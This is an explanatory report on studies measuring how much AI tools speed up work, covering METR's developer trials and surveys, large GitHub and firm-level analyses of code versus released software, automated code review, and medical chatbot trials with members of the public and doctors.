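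Becker and colleagues tested this in several ways. AI slowed programmers who had used Cursor before the study about as much as those who had not. The slowdown also stayed much the same when the researchers left out up to the first eight tasks that each programmer did with AI. This second test provides only limited evidence, because most programmers did not do many more than eight tasks with AI, and dropping the first eight leaves 29 of the 136.

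The researchers also grouped tasks by how many hours the programmer had already spent with Cursor, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Only one programmer appeared to have more experience than that, and he was faster with AI. Willison and others took this as a sign that AI does speed programmers up once they have enough practice. After publication, a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including him changes the estimate for experienced users from roughly 25% less time to roughly no effect.

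Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied to Willison that programmers in some earlier trials had benefited from AI with no more experience of their tools than METR's programmers had. Inexperience therefore does not explain why METR's result was different. METR had also told the forecasters that only 25% of the programmers had used Cursor, an early figure that turned out to be too low, and they still predicted large time savings.

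Rush added that testing highly practised AI users would create another problem, because people who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at programming without it. A trial would then find a larger uplift even if they were no faster with AI than before. A higher uplift among experienced AI users would therefore not by itself show that they had learned to use AI better.

This evidence makes it unlikely that a few dozen hours of practice would have removed the slowdown. But only two participants had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, so the evidence cannot rule out that skills learned over hundreds of hours would have done so, as Rush accepted. Willison agreed that no single cause was likely to explain the whole result, but the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects stood out most to him.

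The result applies to the AI tools of early 2025, since the programmers did most of their tasks that February and March. Becker and colleagues expected that faster, more reliable or better-elicited models could speed up the same people on the same projects. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that developers were gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier, but it could not say how much more because of selection effects in its newer data.

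## Measuring programmers again once agents had spread

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when open-source developers were starting to use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much of a programming task on their own. The results suggest that AI had started to save time, but METR considers them unreliable because by then many developers did not want to work without AI, even for pay. METR has since tried several methods that don't require anyone to give up AI.

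### The second trial

Ten of the original sixteen programmers came back, and METR recruited 47 more. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The programmers had a median of ten years' experience. As before, they proposed their own tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

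| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These are changes in time, so a minus sign means the work went faster with AI. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The figures of 19% more time and 18% less are not directly comparable, because the first covers all sixteen programmers and the second only the ten who returned.

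The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If the size and age of the projects caused the original slowdown, AI should have helped these developers more than the returning ones. Their estimated time saving was smaller, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence against that explanation.

### Why METR distrusts its own estimates

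METR's main concern is that some developers stayed out of the trial. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, as the trial required. One new participant compared going back to the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. If those who refuse gain the most from AI, the average gain among the remaining participants understates the average for all developers.

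Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had also kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

To see how this lowers the estimate, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 4.8 hours and the other three to one hour.

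| Tasks submitted to the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 50 | 36.6 | 27% |
| Nine, holding back one that AI speeds up most | 45 | 35.6 | 21% |
| Seven, holding back all three | 35 | 33.6 | 4% |

AI reduces this programmer's working time by 27%, but the trial would measure only 4% if the programmer submitted none of the three tasks where AI saves the most time. Random assignment cannot correct this because it happens after the programmer has decided what to submit. The 4% is accurate for the seven submitted tasks but understates the saving across all of the programmer's work.

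Although 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks, the share of tasks they held back may be much smaller. METR thinks the missing developers and the missing tasks are both minorities, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose uplift METR most wants to know.

Some of the refusals may have been due to lower pay, since METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

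Some tasks also dropped out after random assignment. Developers were sometimes less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This undermines the comparison, because if people abandon the tasks that prove slowest by hand, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

The time records had become less reliable too. A developer who starts an agent and then works on something unrelated has no obvious way to log the time. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slow, but counting only the minutes spent on the task requires careful records. Some developers also said that the quality of their code or documentation depended on whether they had AI, a difference that comparing times does not measure.

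METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time savings. This conclusion depends on developers being right about which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, developers had some idea of this despite misjudging the overall effect. The tasks that developers held back from the second trial were therefore probably better suited to AI than average, but it is unknown by how much.

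### How much the effect varied within the trial

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), uses METR's published data to look for varying effects. TFD estimated a time saving of 6% over the whole sample.

Before random assignment, developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, the estimated saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. This only modestly supports METR's argument about the missing tasks. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, aiming for a figure that leaned towards large savings. The cut-off also selects longer tasks, because AI can't save an hour on a task that would take 40 minutes without it.

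To compare developers, TFD used a model that estimates a separate effect for each person but pulls the estimates towards the average, which moderates the extreme results that small samples produce. The average estimated saving was 7%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%. TFD reported no margins of error, so it is unclear how much of that gap is real.

TFD then made a rough allowance for selection. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, the overall time saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not offer the result as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because reanalysis cannot recover tasks that nobody submitted, such as one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, a saving of 90%.

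METR considered running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part and follow the rules. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But more people would then refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. METR wants good productivity data partly because they help show how much AI speeds up AI research, the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

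### What transcripts show about seven heavy users

Coding agents leave a transcript of each session, so researchers can study people who would never agree to work without AI. In METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026.

For each day, Deng divided the time an experienced engineer would have needed without AI by the time the staff member spent. Deng had GPT-5 estimate the first figure from shortened transcripts, with instructions to ignore failed or abandoned work and chores that existed only because of the agent, such as setting it up. For the second figure, Deng counted every ten-minute period in which the staff member typed at least one message, and counted it only once even if they were directing several agents.

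The resulting time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. The table gives each person's central estimate and the average number of main agents they ran at once.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.32 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.52 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.40 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
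| E | 3.3 | 1.19 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.3 |

Staff member A often kept more than ten terminal windows open. He wrote detailed plans and told the agents how to check their own work, which sometimes let them run unattended for one to three hours while he started other agents. The factor tends to rise with the number of agents, and Deng suspects that running several at once causes part of the saving. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed some of this benefit.

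Seven people are too few to separate the effect of the number of agents from that of their other differences. Person A also spent far more hours with Claude Code than anyone else and may have had more suitable work. The pattern is looser among the other six, where D has a higher factor than E or F despite running fewer agents.

The estimates are also rough. Deng compared the AI's figures with 34 human estimates and found that the AI's were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually higher. Deng considers this accurate enough to tell a factor of 1 from a factor of 10. The count of time spent with AI can also miss time, because 20 minutes spent reading an agent's output without typing may not be counted.

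Deng treats the factors as soft upper bounds on uplift. When staff estimated their own savings at the end of a day, every answer was below the central estimate from the transcripts. GPT-5 estimated how long tasks would take a generic experienced engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in, so they would be faster. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. In a small sample of one person's pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the time the pull requests were estimated to take without AI.

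### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People take on some work only because they have AI, and it is unclear how uplift should count that work. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings, which AI does not change. Without AI, the work done in that eight-hour day would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5 times.

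If the researcher also divided the day evenly before AI, the old day's work would now take 5 hours instead of 8, with 1 hour of coding and 4 hours of meetings. The uplift on old tasks is therefore 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6 times. The uplift in value depends on what the extra code is worth. If value is the square root of code multiplied by meetings, as in the earlier example of the engineer's documents and pull requests, then value doubles.

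Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the uplift in value lies between the other two under certain assumptions. Write t⁰ and t¹ for the time each task takes before and after AI, and x⁰ and x¹ for how much of each task the person chooses to do. Summing over all tasks:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ ÷ Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ ÷ Σ t¹x¹

With an old-task uplift of 1.6, the researcher could use AI to do 1.6 times as much of every task in their old day. If they choose a different mix of tasks, they must value it at least as highly, so the value of their day rises by a factor of at least 1.6. With a new-task uplift of 2.5, the researcher could have done the new mix before AI at 1/2.5 of its present scale. They chose the old mix instead, so the old day was worth at least 1/2.5 as much as the new one, and value rose by a factor of at most 2.5.

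This assumes that doing twice as much of everything is twice as valuable. The ordering can also be wrong for people who misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

The gap between uplift on new tasks and the value of doing them can be arbitrarily large. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of the two began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Writing one by hand would have taken him months, so the time saving is very large. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him.

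This problem especially affects estimates based on what people do with AI. The research group Epoch AI used AI models to judge how long engineers would have taken to write AI-assisted code without AI, and it treats the implied time saving as an upper bound for this reason. METR makes a similar criticism of an Anthropic estimate that its Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The calculation takes the 80% time saving on tasks that people brought to Claude and applies it to whole categories of work, such as translating documents. But people tend to bring Claude the tasks where it saves the most time, so it probably saves less on the other tasks in each category.

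METR's two trials avoid some of this because developers listed their tasks before knowing whether they could use AI, though the possibility of using it still influenced their choices. METR therefore thinks the trials measured uplift on a mix of tasks between the old and the new.

### What 349 technical workers reported

Employers and forecasters care mostly about the value of work, which can't be measured with a clock. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) therefore surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. They estimated how much AI had changed both the speed and the value of their work.

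To measure value, the survey asked respondents how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed.

METR had expected speed uplift to be higher than value uplift. A worker who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9 times, even if the website has little value. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. The spread in the value answers is also a reason for caution, because the questions about time and about the fraction of value should have given roughly the same result but did not.

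The survey used the same wording for all three dates. The median respondent estimated the uplift in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The first estimate covers the period of METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. The survey's respondents mostly did other kinds of work, so their estimate may have been right, but it can't be confirmed from survey answers alone.

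METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected for the overconfidence revealed by the first trial, but they may have corrected too far. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

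The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, but the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who answer a long survey about AI may well have unusual views on it, so the survey is better evidence of what keen technical users believed in early 2026 than of the average gain.

### One fixed task and two models

In November 2026, METR tried a study design in which participants could not hold back tasks and none had to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time.

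People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

The pilot had no group without AI, so the 1.8 measures Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6, not how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they are without AI if Opus 4.6 doesn't help at all, but about 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 makes them 1.5 times as fast. A series of such comparisons could track how uplift changes from one model to the next, but calculating total uplift would still require someone to do the task without AI.

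The figure also measures time, so the difference in the finished scripts could be larger or smaller. Optimisation often brings big improvements early and small ones later. If the Opus 4.6 group made little progress in its last few hours, reaching its final result in 4.4 hours would be a smaller achievement than the ratio suggests. Because the task was fixed, the result also covers only one kind of research work, with a goal that is unusually easy to measure. Improving a script's running time gives an agent immediate feedback on every change, unlike much of the work in METR's earlier trials.

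## Large gains in code written, small gains in software released

To make software, developers write code, combine changes, review them and release the result. AI may speed up some of these stages far more than others. Two large studies from 2026 measured several stages in the same data, and both found that AI increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

### From lines of code to releases

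*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects, and compared three generations of AI tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as a developer types. The agents that followed edit files and run code while a person watches and approves. The newest agents can work alone on an assigned task and return a finished pull request.

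Because the tools weren't assigned at random, the economists matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request exactly one year before the adoption date. They then compared how much each person's weekly output changed from their own average over the previous 11 weeks. Using developers from a year earlier avoids comparing adopters with people who were already using AI without leaving a public trace.

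The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when an initial burst of experimenting had passed. A commit is a saved set of changes, a repository holds the code for a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a person | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
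| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The last column shows only the agents' own output, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. Agents working alone have a larger effect on pull requests than on commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

Demirer and colleagues add up the columns to get cumulative gains of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. These totals combine results from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so they do not describe one group of developers over time.

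Some of the drop from lines to releases may come from how output was measured. Agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines, but this cannot explain why the effect keeps shrinking between commits and releases. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss. The release figures also cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption (about 2,800 of the 17,300 Claude Code adopters), so they leave out anyone whom AI helped to release software for the first time.

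The 20% gain in releases also varied by tool. It was 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own interactive agent.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, which would raise their output anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but people who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, made 23% more commits. That is far less than the 109% gain from agents, so timing is unlikely to explain most of that gain. But in the comparison with the previous year, anything else that made developers more active in the later year would also look like an effect of AI.

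App stores provide some evidence on what happens after release. Between 2023 and early 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month, and by April 2026 the number reached about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have little time to look for new ones, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which.

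### Who gained most

The least active developers gained most in percentage terms, but the most active added more commits. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter made 217% more commits, which is roughly one extra a week on top of an earlier average of 0.4. The most active quarter made 62% more, or roughly 13 extra a week on top of 20.7.

The main estimates average these individual percentages, which gives a lot of weight to the small gains of occasional contributors. As in the earlier two-task example, this average can differ widely from the change in total output. Low activity on GitHub also doesn't imply low skill, since an expert may work mostly in private repositories.

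*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. It found no significant difference in the gain between junior and senior engineers. Managers gained more, perhaps because AI let them write code again after years of writing little.

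The quarter of users who used AI most produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users produced no more. This doesn't prove that heavier use caused the larger gain, because productive people may also find more uses for AI.

The two studies disagree about why gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and they credit better models more than practice. The study by He and colleagues found that the gain grew as developers accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new model. But by the last of these releases only 36 developers were still working without AI, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect. It also could not detect a benefit that reached users and non-users at the same time, such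 as better automated review.

### More code in 718 firms

Most commercial software is private, so GitHub's public repositories leave out much of what companies do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that track their engineering work with software from the company Jellyfish. The firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that had adopted AI with the change at firms that had not yet done so.

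After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects (12%, 9% and 5%), and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. All these figures average over everyone at the firm, including people who did not use the tools, which probably explains why they are lower than the estimates for individual adopters on GitHub.

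Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed tasks and projects in Jira, a program teams use to track them. A task counts as complete once its code is in use. The number completed rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out one of more than 12%. Firms may therefore have gained a useful 5% or 10%, but not as much as the increase in code would suggest. The tasks also did not seem to get bigger, judging by a machine-learning estimate of how long each would take.

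Firms could also have used the gain to produce the same amount with fewer people. Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but their less precise estimate for engineers rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A modest cut in engineering staff could therefore explain part of the missing output.

Code review is a more likely explanation. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. This is consistent with AI moving some of the work from writing code to checking it. The evidence is observational, though, and if a firm reorganised its teams when it bought AI tools, both changes would have affected its output.

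### Why the gain shrinks at each step

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 30 go on coding. If AI makes coding three times as fast, it takes 10 hours instead of 30, and the project takes 80 hours instead of 100. Total time falls by only 20%, although coding time has fallen by 67%. In general, if coding takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast:

time ratio = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

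Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 70 hours, so it would finish only 1.43 times as fast. If the faster code needed 20 extra hours of review, the saving in the first example would disappear. The same limit applies to any project with several necessary steps, including a harmful one.

This calculation assumes that people can spend the hours they save on the rest of the project. In a company, the programmers and the reviewers may be different people. If programmers submit three times as many changes but reviewers can only check as many as before, unreviewed changes pile up and the company releases no more software than it did.

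Demirer and colleagues describe this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At an elasticity of zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as with bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, a large supply of one input can largely replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort needed at the next. At that value, if code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a firm minimizing its costs would use only about 2.5% more code for each hour of effort.

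In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in what a stage receives raises its output by about 0.75%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and by the formula, this gives 1.54 times as many files. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10%.

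In this model, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4%, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the benefit available from faster code writing alone. Agents working alongside a person raised releases by 20%, which is possible in the model only if agents also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the effects on files, commits and pull requests, which were all larger than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

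The elasticity is a rough figure. Demirer and colleagues chose it to fit the effects of autocomplete and assumed the same value at every stage. They held human effort fixed, although in practice people can use the time they save to do more review. The calculation also depends on the assumption that bottlenecks cause the drop. If developers used AI mostly for experiments they never meant to release, the gains would shrink in much the same way, and the model would overstate how scarce human effort is.

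### When companies automate review

These bottlenecks may be temporary, because companies can reorganise and AI can take over some of the reviewing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers lost productivity when they first adopted AI and gained later. That study used data from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was widespread, but software firms may also need time to adjust. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI can do more of the later stages.

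At the company with the doubling target, pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so they cannot tell how much of it came from AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gain was largest. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

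The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share, down from 39% to 21%.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written pull requests were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures can miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also counted pull requests rather than releases or sales, so it is unclear how much the extra code was worth.

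*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects merged faster than humans' in every month studied. Agents' pull requests were also more likely to receive no review, although this gap was closing. They may therefore have merged faster because nobody checked the code, rather than because checking it had become easier.

Automated review can also create more work for people. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, as they began using GitHub's AI reviewer. Maintainers who had started using it handled about 10% more pull requests than those who had not yet started, with 14% more review comments on each. With an AI review, pull requests from people merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts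 merged more slowly. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

Xu and colleagues suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more changes. Human submissions jumped in the first month but later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of handling more code.

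## Medical chatbots and the skill of working with AI

Medical trials can isolate how the user affects uplift, because researchers can give the same written case to a model alone and to a person using that model. The model alone has usually scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin. Trials with the public and with doctors show where users lose this advantage, and newer trials have tested whether training or better software can recover it.

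### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what to do about a medical problem as though it had come up at home, and to name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

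The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet search or what they already knew. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and the trial continued until every group had produced 600 responses. It ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

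Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing an action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%.

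People who used a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, even though the chatbot alone could name one 19 times in 20. Using it made no detectable difference to what they decided to do, which matters more to a patient. Better communication could have improved that decision only to a limited extent, because the models alone got the decision wrong in more than four cases in ten.

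The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario and had no symptoms of their own. A worried patient might give a chatbot more detail, or might be too stressed to describe the problem clearly.

### What users left out and what they ignored

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for conditions the chatbots mentioned. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

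| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred largely because the models received less information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully answer.

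The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to an emergency department. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

The second drop occurred between the conversation and the user's answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Part of the drop may reflect users' shorter lists, which had fewer chances to include a correct condition.

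Some users did much better. A few steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes, and one deliberately held back a detail and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models with exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and chose ones that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. An exam question already contains the relevant facts in medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical benchmarks in general for starting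 only after someone has put the case into that form.

The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which another model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, compared with about a third for real users, and chose the best action in 57.3%. They also behaved far more uniformly than real users. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did.

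Simulated patients and real people mostly struggled with different scenarios. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on the course of action, real users scored only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship. A developer who relied on these simulations would have overestimated how much the chatbots helped and learned little about where people go wrong.

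### Doctors with a chatbot, with training and with better software

An early trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4, even though doctors should avoid many of these problems. They know which symptoms matter, and when they work from a written case they can paste all of it into the chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of complex cases. Graders who did not know which doctors had used AI scored their diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 scored 92% when it worked on the cases without a doctor.

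Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that their trial did not test these explanations. The task may also matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors in late 2023 and early 2024, those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it when deciding how to manage a patient's care, where there is often no clear right answer.

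Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the 2024 cases and scoring scheme but changed the software. Their version of GPT-4 analysed each case itself, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, and criticised both. The 70 doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 85% if they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored 87%.

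Everett and colleagues credit the AI's design for the gain, because doctors without AI and the AI alone each scored about the same as in the earlier trial. But no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot, so they are comparing two trials with different participants. In the earlier trial, 32% of doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. A facilitator also showed doctors in the later trial how to paste in the whole case. Either difference could explain part of the gain.

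When doctors answered first, their diagnoses seem to have influenced the new software's, which makes it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

A team led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi tried training instead. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which doctors in Pakistan took 20 hours of instruction in using AI and recognising its errors. The 58 who completed the trial averaged 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% with conventional resources. The AI alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. The doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi's university, LUMS, says involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed.

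This uplift is far larger than in the 2024 trial, but this evidence doesn't show that the training caused the difference. Every doctor received the training, including those without AI, so the trial measured only what access to AI adds for trained doctors. The baseline was also 43%, compared with 74% in the 2024 trial, which left much more room for AI to help.

Training did not stop doctors from following bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

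In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citing sources would help doctors judge an AI's advice. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, read the AI's answer with its citations, say whether the citations supported it, and then answer again. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they did not.

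But apparent support also made wrong answers more persuasive. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. These numbers are small, and doctors who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have judged its citations more generously. Presentation also mattered in radiology, where *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* attributes differences between groups of doctors using GPT-4 to the format of the model's explanations.

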